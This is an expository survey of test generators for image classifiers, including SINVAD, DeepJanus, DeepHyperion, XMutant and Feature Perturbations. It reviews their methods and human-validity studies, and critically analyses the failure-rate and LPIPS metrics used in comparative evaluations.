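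To check that the images from the genetic algorithm lie near the border between two classes, they also switched off random neurons in the classifier and measured how much its predictions varied. On a scale where 0 means no variation, the generated digits averaged 0.75 and ordinary test digits 0.14.

In a longer journal study, Kang, Feldt and Yoo, in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, asked people about such images. They took 100 handwritten digits and 100 handwritten letters as seeds. For each seed, SINVAD produced an image on the border between the original class and another one, for example between 7 and 9. Two adversarial attacks, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, then produced images on the border between the same two classes. More than 500 people made about 18,000 assessments of these images and the unaltered seeds. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled each of the two classes,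 and the researchers turned the ratings into a confusion score:

confusion = 5 − |rating for the new class − rating for the original class|

An obvious 7 might get a rating of 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", which gives a confusion of 1. If both ratings are 3, the confusion is 5.

SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters. FGSM came second. When a SINVAD score was paired at random with an FGSM score, SINVAD's was higher more often than lower, by 26 percentage points for digits and 30 for letters. People spent an average of 7.2 seconds on SINVAD's digits, compared with 6.1 on unaltered ones.

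Kang and colleagues also added the two ratings together, because an image of static would get a 1 for both classes and count as highly confusing. The sum averaged 6.12 for SINVAD's digits and 6.24 for the unaltered ones, while static would score about 2. This is good evidence that SINVAD's images still look like digits.

The summed rating is not evidence that SINVAD's images are true failures. A clear 7 rated 5 for one class and 1 for another has the same sum as an image rated 3 for both, which has no single correct label. The attacked images resembled their original class more than SINVAD's did, so the attacks probably preserved labels better in this study. Kang and colleagues regard confusion as a success because they wanted to know whether the latent space matches human perception. They reason that a search limited to realistic images can fool an accurate classifier only with images that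 are also hard for people. If they are right, fewer of the failures SINVAD finds will be real faults when the classifier is more accurate.

### Searching for weak spots

SINVAD can also give useful results without a correct label for every image. The tester picks a starting class and a target class, then records how often the search gets from one to the other. With 1,000 attempts in each direction, the search turned 4s into 9s and 9s into 4s more than 90% of the time, but succeeded less than 20% of the time between 0 and 1. The ordinary test set contains too few errors to show such differences clearly.

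Kang and colleagues used these success rates to detect mislabelled training data. They swapped a share of the labels between two digits that the classifier rarely confuses, such as 0 and 1, and trained a new network for each share. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the rise in SINVAD's success rate correlated with that share at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on test images. For small photographs, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. Once at least 20% of the labels were mixed, the error rate on test images was about as good an indicator as SINVAD's success rate.

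Kang and colleagues subtracted the success rate for a network trained on clean labels, but a tester who suspects bad labels usually has no such network. Without one, a high success rate between 4 and 9 might be due to wrong labels or just to the similarity of the two digits.

### Dependence on the VAE

SINVAD can only test a model with images that its VAE can generate. A VAE with a very small latent vector loses unusual details. In one example from the journal study, such VAEs reconstructed an odd-looking 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9, although the search had not changed anything.

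The problem is greater with photographs. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes, with the images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. It classified 67.4% of the original test images correctly. Just encoding and decoding those images reduced accuracy to 59.5% with a large modern VAE and to 32.6% with a simple one. A classifier that gets a seed right may therefore get its reconstruction wrong. The genetic algorithm would give that reconstruction nearly the best possible score, because it is still very close to the seed in the latent space. Testers can avoid this by checking that the classifier also gets the seed's reconstruction right.

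A better VAE takes more memory to train. Kang and colleagues could not retrain the large one because training it can take up to 99 gigabytes of graphics memory. A VAE also learns the imbalances in its training data. If a dataset has few faces from one ethnic group, the VAE will rarely generate such faces, which makes it hard to discover with SINVAD that a face classifier handles them badly.

### Changes inside a GAN

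*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) presents Feature Perturbations, a method that works on full-sized ImageNet pictures of 512 × 512 pixels. It uses BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) whose generator has 18 layers. The early layers tend to control large features such as an object's shape and position, while the later ones handle materials, edges and colours.

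The method changes the output of the first six layers. If layer i normally turns the previous output o_{i−1} into g_i(o_{i−1}), the altered generator computes:

o_i = g_i(o_{i−1}) + p_i

All the changes p_i start at zero. Gradient steps then adjust them until the classifier under test assigns the picture to a chosen wrong class by a set margin. To keep the changes small overall, the method in principle limits their combined L2 norm, but Dunn and colleagues found that the steps were small enough for the search to succeed before the norm grew too large. Unlike SINVAD's search, this one requires the classifier's gradients, so it is a white-box method.

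Dunn and colleagues tested their method on classifiers with deliberate faults, in which the network used an irrelevant feature to tell two classes apart. For example, a classifier might distinguish castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. Their method detected the planted faults, which existing methods missed. A pixel attack could also make such a classifier mistake a castle for a palace, but the faint noise it adds would not show the tester that the classifier relies on the sky.

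In earlier experiments by the same group, people gave about 80% of the altered images their original label. Dunn and colleagues consider this high enough for finding faults, and it is if a person looks at the results, but a program that only counted failures would include the other 20%. The method also depends on BigGAN, just as SINVAD depends on its VAE.

### DeepJanus and the border of correct behaviour

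DeepJanus, introduced by Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, needs no generative network. A program called Potrace converts an MNIST digit to pure black and white, removes specks, and traces the outline with Bézier curves. A cubic Bézier curve has a start point, an end point and two control points, which pull the curve towards them. The middle of the curve lies at:

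⅛ · start + ⅜ · first control point + ⅜ · second control point + ⅛ · end

DeepJanus picks one of these points at random and moves it by at most 0.6 units on a 28 × 28 grid. If it moves a control point by the full 0.6, the middle of the curve shifts by ⅜ × 0.6, or about 0.2 units. Ordinary graphics software then converts the digit back into pixels. If the new image is identical to the previous one, DeepJanus makes another change.

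DeepJanus searches over pairs of digit drawings. Each pair starts as two copies of a seed that the classifier labels correctly, with a small change to one copy. The aim is to find two nearly identical digits, only one of which the classifier labels correctly. The border of correct behaviour, which Riccio and Tonella call the frontier, lies somewhere between them.

The tester then looks at the misclassified digit. If it is still an obvious 5, the border is in the wrong place and the classifier has a fault. If nobody can tell whether it is a 5 or a 6, the classifier stayed correct for as long as anyone could expect. A search for single failures would not be limited to the area near the border, so it might return images far beyond it, which people are less likely to recognise.

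DeepJanus scores every pair on two objectives. The first rewards variety and similarity within the pair:

f₁ = distance to the nearest pair in the archive − k · distance between the two members

The archive contains the best border pairs found so far, and distances are the Euclidean distances between the pixels. Riccio and Tonella set k to 0.1 for digits, so variety counts for more. The second objective measures how close the pair is to the border. With m₁ and m₂ for the classifier's margins on the two members:

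f₂ = m₁ · m₂ if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

The search tries to raise f₁ and lower f₂. A margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, so the product of the two margins is negative only if the border runs between the members. The product is positive if the classifier is right about both members or wrong about both, so lowering it also moves pairs that have gone too far past the border back towards it.

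### Selection and the archive

These objectives often conflict, because a pair may be unlike anything in the archive but far from the border. DeepJanus handles this with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | Margins | f₂ (lower is better) | Distance to archive | Distance between members | f₁ (higher is better) |
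|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 and −0.05 | −1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| B | 0.20 and −0.10 | −1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.12 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| D | −0.30 and −0.20 | 0.06 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

A dominates B, since both are on the border and A has the higher f₁. It also dominates D, which is worse on both objectives. But neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is on the border and C is more unusual. NSGA-II therefore ranks A and C first, and B and D second. Among pairs of equal rank, it first selects those whose scores differ most from the others'.

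Only pairs on the border can enter the archive. For digits, a new pair is added if it is more than 4 units from every pair already there, as A is. If it were only 3 units from its nearest neighbour, it could only replace that neighbour, and only if its own two members were closer together than the neighbour's two members. A higher threshold gives a smaller archive of more varied pairs.

The archive also affects the search, because once it contains a certain kind of distorted 5, similar pairs get a low f₁ and the population moves elsewhere. In preliminary runs without this reward for variety, the search covered only a tiny part of the border. DeepJanus also replaces up to ten of the worst pairs in each generation with new ones, preferably from seeds that haven't yet led to an archived pair.

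Neither objective includes the distance from the seed. SINVAD's genetic algorithm keeps its images near the original digit, but a DeepJanus pair can move far from its seed over thousands of generations as long as its two members stay close to each other. The only check on the label is that the classifier under test still assigns the expected label to one member.

### The borders of a good and a bad classifier

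Riccio and Tonella compared two digit classifiers with the same design. They trained one properly, to an accuracy of 99.11%, and the other with a learning rate that was too low, which left it at 84.34%. They showed people 90 misclassified border digits from each classifier, one person per image, and asked which digit the image showed and how sure they were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Classifier | Recognised as the seed's digit | Average confidence when recognised |
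|---|---|---|
| Good (99.11%) | 69 of 90 | 0.46 |
| Bad (84.34%) | 82 of 90 | 1.52 |

91% of the bad classifier's border images kept their label, compared with 77% of the good classifier's. The confidence ratings widen this gap. A rating of 0 meant "borderline" and 1 meant "quite confident", so people often recognised the good classifier's images without being sure. Many of the 69 are probably too doubtful to count as valid.

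In another survey, pairs of people compared one image from each classifier's border. Both people found the bad classifier's image easier to read in 77 cases and the good classifier's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. A developer could therefore learn something about a classifier's quality by looking at its border. This fits the finding that adversarial attacks on robust networks are more likely to change what people see.

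Riccio and Tonella also tried to measure quality automatically, by calculating how far the misclassified images were from a standard 5 in a computer font. The average distance was 10.60 for the good classifier and 10.33 for the bad one. The difference was statistically significant over ten runs but less than 3%, even though the classifiers' error rates differ by a factor of more than 17. DLFuzz, which alters pixels, gave distances of 9.89 and 9.98, with no significant difference. The human judgements are much stronger evidence for the method than this measure. DeepJanus can also reshape the roads in a driving simulator, which a later section covers.

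### A map of failures

An archive of border pairs doesn't directly show which kinds of digits cause errors. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same vector drawings but arranges the results on a map. One axis might be stroke thickness and the other slant, so one cell might contain thin digits that lean left.

DeepHyperion uses the MAP-Elites algorithm. It picks a filled cell at random, slightly changes its drawing, and measures the new drawing's thickness and slant to find the cell where it belongs. If that cell is empty, the new drawing goes in. Otherwise, the new drawing replaces the current one only if the classifier's margin on the new one is lower. The algorithm compares drawings only within a cell, so a thin digit that is hard for the classifier can't replace a thick one that is easier.

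The features have to match what people see. Three researchers rated 630 digits for four features, then looked for formulas that agreed with the ratings. The number of light pixels correlated with perceived thickness (0.67), the distance between separate pieces of the stroke with how broken the digit looked (0.90), and the slope of a line fitted through the digit with perceived slant (0.43). Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped the fourth feature, smoothness, because the best formula had a correlation of only 0.05 and the raters often disagreed with one another.

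Each tool ran 30 times for an hour, with seed images of the digit 5. With a map of slant and thickness, DeepHyperion found an average of 7,292 failures per run, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. These totals are a poor measure of DeepJanus, because its archive is designed to reject most similar pairs. The number of different cells with at least one failure is a fairer measure. On this map, DeepHyperion found failures in over 250 more cells than the next best tool, although its algorithm is designed to fill cells. The counts include every misclassified image, whether or not people can read it.

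A map can also suggest why the classifier fails. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues divided the number of failures by the number of drawings the search generated there. If nearly all the thin, left-leaning 5s fail, the developer can look for more such digits to train on. This ratio does not measure the error rate on real handwriting, because most of the drawings descend from drawings already difficult for the classifier.

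### Using heatmaps to choose mutations

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion both change their drawings at random. XMutant, the tool that Chen and colleagues introduce, uses a heatmap instead. This is an image that marks how strongly each pixel influenced the classifier's decision, from 0 to 1. XMutant assigns every pixel to a nearby control point and gives control point k a weight:

w_k = Σ_i H_i / max(1, d_i)

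H_i is the heatmap value of pixel i, and d_i is its distance from the control point. Suppose a control point has three pixels with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 at distances of 3, 2 and 1. Its weight is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, and XMutant is twice as likely to pick it as one with a weight of 0.35. XMutant then moves the chosen point towards the centre of the influential pixels around it. It uses no fitness function and keeps changing the drawing until the classifier misclassifies it or the budget runs out.

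Chen and colleagues tested it on nearly 2,000 MNIST digits and compared it with DeepJanus's random mutations. These are the shares of seeds that led to a failure:

| Method | After 200 changes | After 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random point, random direction | 15% | 70% |
| Point chosen by heatmap, random direction | 24% | 78% |
| Point and direction chosen by heatmap | 77% | 99% |

The figures are for SmoothGrad, one of three methods used to compute heatmaps. Most of the gain comes from the direction of the change. Computing the heatmap makes each change take 87% longer, but XMutant was still 3.7 times as efficient as random mutation with that extra time included. The comparison covers only the mutation step, since the baseline had no pairs, objectives or archive. XMutant needs gradients to compute the heatmaps, while DeepJanus needs only the confidence scores.

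Ten people then looked at a sample of the failures. They saw some digit in roughly 90% of XMutant's images after about 300 changes, and the original digit in roughly 70%. By that point, 88% of the seeds had led to a failure, so perhaps 62% (0.88 × 0.70) had led to a true failure, in which the original digit was still recognisable. Random mutation had produced failures for only 26% of the seeds, and people recognised fewer of its images, so XMutant still did clearly better. XMutant preserved the label no better than DeepJanus did in the 2020 study, though the two studies used different classifiers and asked different questions.

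### The lack of drawings for natural images

DeepJanus, DeepHyperion and XMutant all need an editable description of the image. Potrace can produce one automatically for a digit, because a digit is a single bright shape on a black background. It can't do this for a photograph of a dog, which would need separate parameters for the pose, fur, lighting and background.

Even a good description doesn't give the tester full control over the features. Moving a control point on a digit can change its thickness and slant together, so DeepHyperion has to measure every drawing after changing it. *SeFaR* (2026), which describes a method for testing one feature at a time, requires that an altered image differ from the original only in the chosen feature, that the changes cover the feature's range, and that the results look realistic.

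Kang and colleagues argue that generative models are more general, since nobody has to write the description by hand. Their evidence for photographs is limited, because they tested SINVAD on ImageNet only with 32 × 32 pixel images and asked people only about digits and letters.

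## A comparison of four test generators by failure rate and image similarity

The published results for DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD can't be compared directly because each tool's developers tested it on different networks and with different measures. In April 2025, Mzoughi and colleagues ran all four on the same images. DeepHunter repeatedly distorts images that add coverage, DeepFault changes pixels to activate neurons linked to past errors, AdvGAN trains a network to produce perturbations, and SINVAD searches the latent space of a VAE.

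### Set-up and results

The study used three pretrained networks: LeNet-5, a small early design, for MNIST digits; VGG16, which has 16 layers, for CIFAR-10; and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet photographs of 300 × 300 pixels. For each dataset, Mzoughi and colleagues took 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly and split them into ten folds of 100. They ran each tool with its default settings on every fold and averaged the results. They also averaged DeepHunter's results over six coverage criteria and DeepFault's over its three suspiciousness formulas.

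They used five measures:

- The failure rate per seed is the share of seed images from which the tool made at least one misclassified image.
- The failure rate per generated image is the share of all the tool's images that the network misclassified.
- LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look. Identical images score 0.
- Perturbation size is the average L2 norm of the change to the pixels. The standard deviation is in brackets below.
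- Time is the number of seconds per image, measured on ten seeds.

| Tool | Dataset | Failures per seed | Failures per generated image | LPIPS | Perturbation size | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | MNIST | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 2.50 (0.64) | 2.15 |
| DeepHunter | CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 4.47 (1.81) | 46.3 |
| DeepHunter | ImageNet | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 12.26 (4.56) | 1,080 |
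| DeepFault | MNIST | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 (0.02) | 0.18 |
| DeepFault | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 (0.51) | 0.97 |
| DeepFault | ImageNet | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 (0.30) | 743 |
| AdvGAN | MNIST | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 (0.52) | 15.6 |
| AdvGAN | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 (0.72) | 25.2 |
| AdvGAN | ImageNet | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 (0.10) | 60 |
| SINVAD | MNIST | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 (1.45) | 57.6 |
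| SINVAD | CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 (4.93) | 87 |
| SINVAD | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite (0) | 540 |

### Failures per seed and per generated image

On every dataset, DeepFault and AdvGAN each have the same failure rate per seed as per generated image, as they would if they made one image from each seed. DeepHunter makes many images from each seed. On CIFAR-10, it found a failure for 72% of the seeds, although the network misclassified only 6% of the generated images. If a tool makes 20 versions of a seed and each has an independent 6% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.94^20, or 71%.

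The study doesn't report how many images each tool made, but the two rates imply a minimum. For every 100 seeds, DeepHunter found failures from 72, so it made at least 72 failed images. Those were only 6% of its total, so it made at least 1,200 images, or an average of 12 per seed. A tool can therefore raise its rate per seed just by running longer and making more attempts.

The failure rate also depends on how a tool divides its attempts among the seeds. Vekariya and colleagues, who also tested LeNet-5 on MNIST, got failures from 63.6% of the seeds with DeepHunter's selection method, fairly close to the 71.4% here. The figure was far lower with TensorFuzz's method, as described earlier. The networks and distortions were the same, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a more robust network.

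SINVAD's results on CIFAR-10 differ in the other direction, with failure rates of 52% per seed and 80% per generated image. SINVAD must have made more images from some seeds than from others, because the per-seed rate can't be lower than the per-image rate if every seed yields the same number of images. For example, if it made one image from each of 65 out of 100 seeds and none from the rest, and 52 of those images failed, the rates would be 52% and 80%.

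### A perfect score with black images

SINVAD has the highest failure rate on ImageNet, 100% by both measures. Mzoughi and colleagues could not get its VAE to work with ImageNet-sized photographs, and it produced invalid images, such as plain black ones. EfficientNetB3 has to assign one of its thousand labels even to a black image, and that label will almost never match the seed's.

A program that ignored the seed and always returned the same black image would do very well on these measures. The classifier would give that image the same label every time, so it would count as a failure for every seed from any other class. If the classes are equally common, the failure rate would be 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. These rates are higher than DeepHunter's on all three datasets and AdvGAN's on two.

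Mzoughi and colleagues identify SINVAD's ImageNet images as invalid but still count them in their formulas for the failure rates. The infinite perturbation size must also be a calculation error. A 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 values, so if each lies between 0 and 1, the L2 norm of a change can't exceed √270,000, or about 520. The black images come from the VAE, not from SINVAD's search method, which Riccio and Tonella combined with BigGAN for their own ImageNet tests.

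### How LPIPS compares images

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, developed LPIPS because pixel distances often disagree with what people see. Blurring a photograph, for instance, changes its appearance a lot but its L2 distance only a little. LPIPS runs both images through a trained network and compares the outputs of several layers:

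d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l · W_l)) · Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l(h,w) − ŷ₀_l(h,w))‖²

Layer l produces an H_l × W_l grid, and each position holds a list with one number for each feature the layer detects. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, which gives ŷ for one image and ŷ₀ for the other. It subtracts one from the other, multiplies each feature's difference by a weight from w_l, and adds up the squares. It then averages these sums over the grid and adds the averages from all the layers. For example, if a layer has two features and outputs (3, 4) at one position for the first image and (4, 3) for the second, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights set to 1, the sum of squares at that position is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

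Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from human judgements. They showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, and the L2 distance agreed with them 63.2% of the time. Distances computed from AlexNet, the network Mzoughi and colleagues used for LPIPS, agreed with people 68.9% of the time even before any weights were learned, about halfway between those two figures.

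Later tests found weaknesses in LPIPS. *CLPIPS* (2026) compared LPIPS with people's rankings of AI-generated images by similarity and found a rank correlation of only 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes an attack that pushed nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images above an LPIPS of 0.5 by changing each pixel by at most 0.05, which people barely notice. So DeepFault's score of 0.44 on ImageNet, though high, doesn't prove that people would see much difference. DeepFault excites neurons inside a classifier, and LPIPS measures changes inside another classifier, so LPIPS may exaggerate how visible DeepFault's changes are.

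Zhang and colleagues used patches of photographs, so their results are not evidence that LPIPS works on handwritten digits. The MNIST results give some reason to doubt that it does, because DeepFault's changes were about 29 times smaller than AdvGAN's, yet DeepFault has the worse LPIPS score.

### Similarity and realism

Mzoughi and colleagues treat a low LPIPS score as a sign that an image looks natural, although they call it a proxy and warn that other measures might give different results. LPIPS measures only how close an image is to its seed. A photograph of a dog with faint static added can get a low score even if no camera would produce that static, while a real photograph of the same dog from another angle would probably get a high one.

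This puts SINVAD at a disadvantage, because it searches a latent space so that it can make large changes and still produce something like a real digit. Kang and colleagues called human perception "the only true guide" to realism, but nobody judged the images in the 2025 comparison. The failure rates therefore include an unknown number of images that no longer match their original label, so they can't be treated as rates of true failures.

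Mzoughi and colleagues also report that higher failure rates tend to go with less natural images, especially on complex datasets. On MNIST, however, AdvGAN has both the highest failure rate and the best LPIPS score. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault fits the pattern, with the most failures and the worst LPIPS score, but SINVAD has the fewest failures per seed and a score nearly as bad. The pattern is clearest on ImageNet, where much of it comes from SINVAD's black images. Without SINVAD, only three tools remain, and AdvGAN has fewer failures per seed than DeepHunter but a worse LPIPS score.

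The four tools differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test this trade-off well. Running one tool on one network at several strengths and asking people to label the resulting images would be more informative.

### Perturbation size and variety

The study measures diversity by the standard deviation of the perturbation size. Suppose a tool brightens every pixel of one digit by 0.05 and every pixel of another by 0.15. The L2 norms of these perturbations are far apart, at 1.4 and 4.2, but both digits have undergone the same kind of change. If the tool instead tilts one digit and thickens another, and the norms are equal, the standard deviation is zero even though the changes differ.

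The standard deviation also tends to be larger when the changes are larger. Measured by standard deviation, SINVAD is the most diverse tool on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the standard deviation is divided by the average size of the changes, DeepHunter ranks highest on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, its ratio is 0.40, compared with 0.17 for SINVAD. This is evidence that the strength of DeepHunter's changes varied, but it doesn't establish that they exposed different faults.

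DeepHunter's results on complex images may be weaker because it picks its distortions at random, while AdvGAN learns which changes cause errors. This is more likely than Mzoughi and colleagues' explanation that DeepHunter's perturbations are small. On ImageNet, its average perturbation was nearly ten times AdvGAN's, but the two tools found failures for about the same share of seeds.

### DeepFault and default settings

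DeepFault's failure rate varies more than any other tool's, from 1% on MNIST to 90% on CIFAR-10. Mzoughi's master's thesis, *Building Robust Deep Learning Models for Visual Perception Tasks* (2025), which includes the same comparison, nonetheless describes DeepFault's performance as more stable than that of the generative tools.

The study attributes the 1% failure rate to a mismatch between DeepFault's method and simple images. The tool's original evaluation, *DeepFault* (2019), makes this doubtful. On three small MNIST networks, DeepFault's images reduced accuracy to roughly 10 to 50%, so most of the images caused errors. Their average L2 change was about 2.0, some 15 times the 0.13 in the later study. Changes as small as the later study's will rarely alter the network's label, however well the tool chooses the neurons. The original experiments used preliminary runs to choose a step size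 for each kind of network, while Mzoughi and colleagues kept the defaults. LeNet-5 also has a different design from the earlier networks, so the step size may not be the whole explanation.

Averaging over the three formulas can hide further differences. In the original tests with ten suspicious neurons, the formula D* left CIFAR-10 networks with at least 90% accuracy, so it found very few failures. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the three formulas averaged a 90% failure rate, so D* must have reached at least 70%, since neither of the other two could exceed 100%.

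### Cost and larger images

The evidence on running time is more useful, once one-off time is separated from the time needed for each image. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* that AdvGAN takes less than a hundredth of a second to make 1,000 images after training. Nearly all of the 15.6 to 60 seconds per image in the later study must therefore be training time or other overhead, divided among only ten seeds. On ImageNet, the total is about ten minutes, which would be 0.6 seconds per image if spread over 1,000 images.

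DeepHunter has to repeat its search for each new seed, so 1,000 ImageNet seeds would take 12.5 days at 1,080 seconds each. Its running time also depends heavily on the coverage criterion, and the average over six criteria does not show this.

An ImageNet photograph in this study has 344 times as many values as an MNIST digit. From MNIST to ImageNet, the time per image rose about 500-fold for DeepHunter and 4,200-fold for DeepFault, but only fourfold for AdvGAN. SINVAD's time rose ninefold, but it no longer produced usable images. Each dataset had its own network, so the effects of image size and network design can't be separated.

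None of the tools worked on ImageNet without changes. Mzoughi and colleagues had to rewrite the part of DeepHunter that records neuron activity and make it skip some layers. They also had to adapt DeepFault to the new network and enlarge AdvGAN's generator. Even switching datasets often meant editing many separate files. This is good evidence that getting such tools to run on a modern classifier takes considerable work.

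The failure rates on ImageNet are weaker evidence about the classifier itself. AdvGAN fooled EfficientNetB3 on only 32% of the seeds, but its average perturbation was much smaller than on CIFAR-10. Larger perturbations might fool the network on many of the other 68%.

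## A study of whether people recognise the generated images

The 2025 comparison of four generators counted every misclassified image as a failure, even a plain black one, because nobody looked at the images. In an earlier study, presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in May 2023, Riccio and Tonella collected failures from five test generators and asked 220 people what each image showed. The generators were DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which change pixels; SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, which change values inside a generative model; and DeepJanus, which changes vector drawings.

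### The task for the crowdworkers

The study used images from MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN. SVHN contains 600,000 small colour pictures of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. To save computing time, Riccio and Tonella used one class per dataset: every seed was meant to show a 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and a pizza for ImageNet. Each tool ran without a time limit until it had 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. They did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet because it cannot draw photographs. The tools produced 1,080 images in total.

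Riccio and Tonella recruited the judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. They published 110 surveys, each with about ten images from several tools. Every survey also contained an attention check, an image with an obvious answer, and the researchers rejected the answers of anyone who got it wrong. Two people completed each survey, and no image appeared in more than one survey, so every image had two judges.

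For the digits, a judge picked one of the ten digits or an option such as "not a handwritten digit". ImageNet's thousand classes were too many to choose from, so the options for those images were pizza, the class the network had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object.

An image was valid if both judges assigned it to a class, and invalid if both rejected it. Riccio and Tonella removed images that only one judge assigned to a class. Under this rule, an image that one judge reads as a 5 and the other as a 6 still counts as valid, although the disagreement suggests that it is ambiguous.

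### Validity and label preservation

This table gives validity as a percentage of the images on which the judges agreed, and label preservation as a percentage of the valid images only.

| Dataset | Tool | Judges agreed | Valid | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 of 100 | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99 of 100 | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 96 of 100 | 100% | 58% |
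| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94 of 100 | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96 of 100 | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 of 100 | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73 of 100 | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 74 of 100 | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75 of 100 | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76 of 100 | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 of 20 | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 100% | 95% |
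| ImageNet | SINVAD | 10 of 20 | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% |

At least 96% of DLFuzz's images were valid on every dataset. For SINVAD's house numbers the figure was 90%, but only 9% of the valid images still looked like 5s. The judges recognised the rest as house numbers but read a different digit. One image that started as a 5, for example, looked like a 1 to them. A tester who checked only for validity would accept 90% of SINVAD's house numbers without noticing that most of them no longer showed the original digit.

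Every tool did worse on house numbers than on MNIST. The judges disagreed about whether roughly a quarter to a third of the house-number images were valid, compared with at most 7% of the MNIST digits. The house-number images are blurry, and some include part of a neighbouring digit.

In their conference slides, Riccio and Tonella report overall figures of 88% valid and 69% label-preserving. These are simple averages of the fourteen rows above, so a row with 20 ImageNet images counts as much as a row with 100 digits.

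### True failures per 100 reported failures

A tester needs to know how many of the reported failures are true failures. Neither percentage gives this number directly, but a tester can work it out using the study's counts of valid and invalid images. For SINVAD on house numbers, the judges agreed about 74 of the 100 images and found 67 of them valid. Of those 67 images, 6 (9%) kept their label.

Here is the same calculation for three tools on house numbers. The base is all 100 reported failures.

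| Outcome | DLFuzz | DeepXplore | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagreed about validity | 27 | 32 | 26 |
| Invalid | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| Valid, but no longer a 5 | 35 | 11 | 61 |
| True failure | 35 | 41 | 6 |

Excluding the disputed images raises the shares to 48% for DLFuzz, 60% for DeepXplore and 8% for SINVAD. DeepXplore made far more invalid images than DLFuzz but at least as many true failures, so ranking the tools by validity would be misleading. On MNIST, 98 of DLFuzz's 100 reported failures were true, compared with 69 of DeepXplore's and 56 of SINVAD's. Across all tools and datasets, the judges confirmed 537 of the 1,080 reported failures, or 50%.

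The disputed images might include a few more true failures. Some of the 61 valid SINVAD images whose label had changed could also reveal errors. For example, if the generator expected a 5 but people see a 1 and the network answers 7, both the generator and the network are wrong. Riccio and Tonella don't report how often the judges agreed with the network, so the calculation can't separate these errors from cases where the network was right.

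To obtain one confirmed true failure on house numbers, a tester would have to show people about 17 images from SINVAD but only 3 from DLFuzz. The study doesn't give the tools' running times, so it can't show which finds true failures fastest.

### Changes to pixels

DLFuzz makes faint changes, so its images stay close to the seed and usually keep their label. DeepXplore's lighting change is stronger and turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella point out that these tools either have no distance limit or limit only each individual change, so many small changes can add up. They recommend limiting the total distance from the seed.

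Images so close to the seed add little new, so Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the methods. A generative model would make new images, an automatic check would remove the invalid ones, and a pixel-based tool would use the rest as seeds. Somebody would still have to label those seeds, because the validity check doesn't determine which digit an image shows.

The faintness of the changes also doesn't explain why only half of DLFuzz's valid house numbers kept their label. The changes may have altered what people saw, which Bartoldson and colleagues found can happen in CIFAR-10 photographs, which are the same size as SVHN pictures. Or people might have misread many of the seeds even without the changes. The study reports no human results for unaltered house numbers, so we can't tell which explanation is right. In addition, a judge who saw a 5 next to a 2 could choose only one digit, whereas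 people in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* could answer "both".

An earlier study of the Feature Perturbations method, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), had a better procedure for telling whether the method had changed an image's class or the original had never shown the intended one. People first voted on whether the generative model's original picture showed the intended class, and the researchers discarded it if the majority said no. People judged the altered version only if the original passed this vote.

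### Changes to latent vectors and drawings

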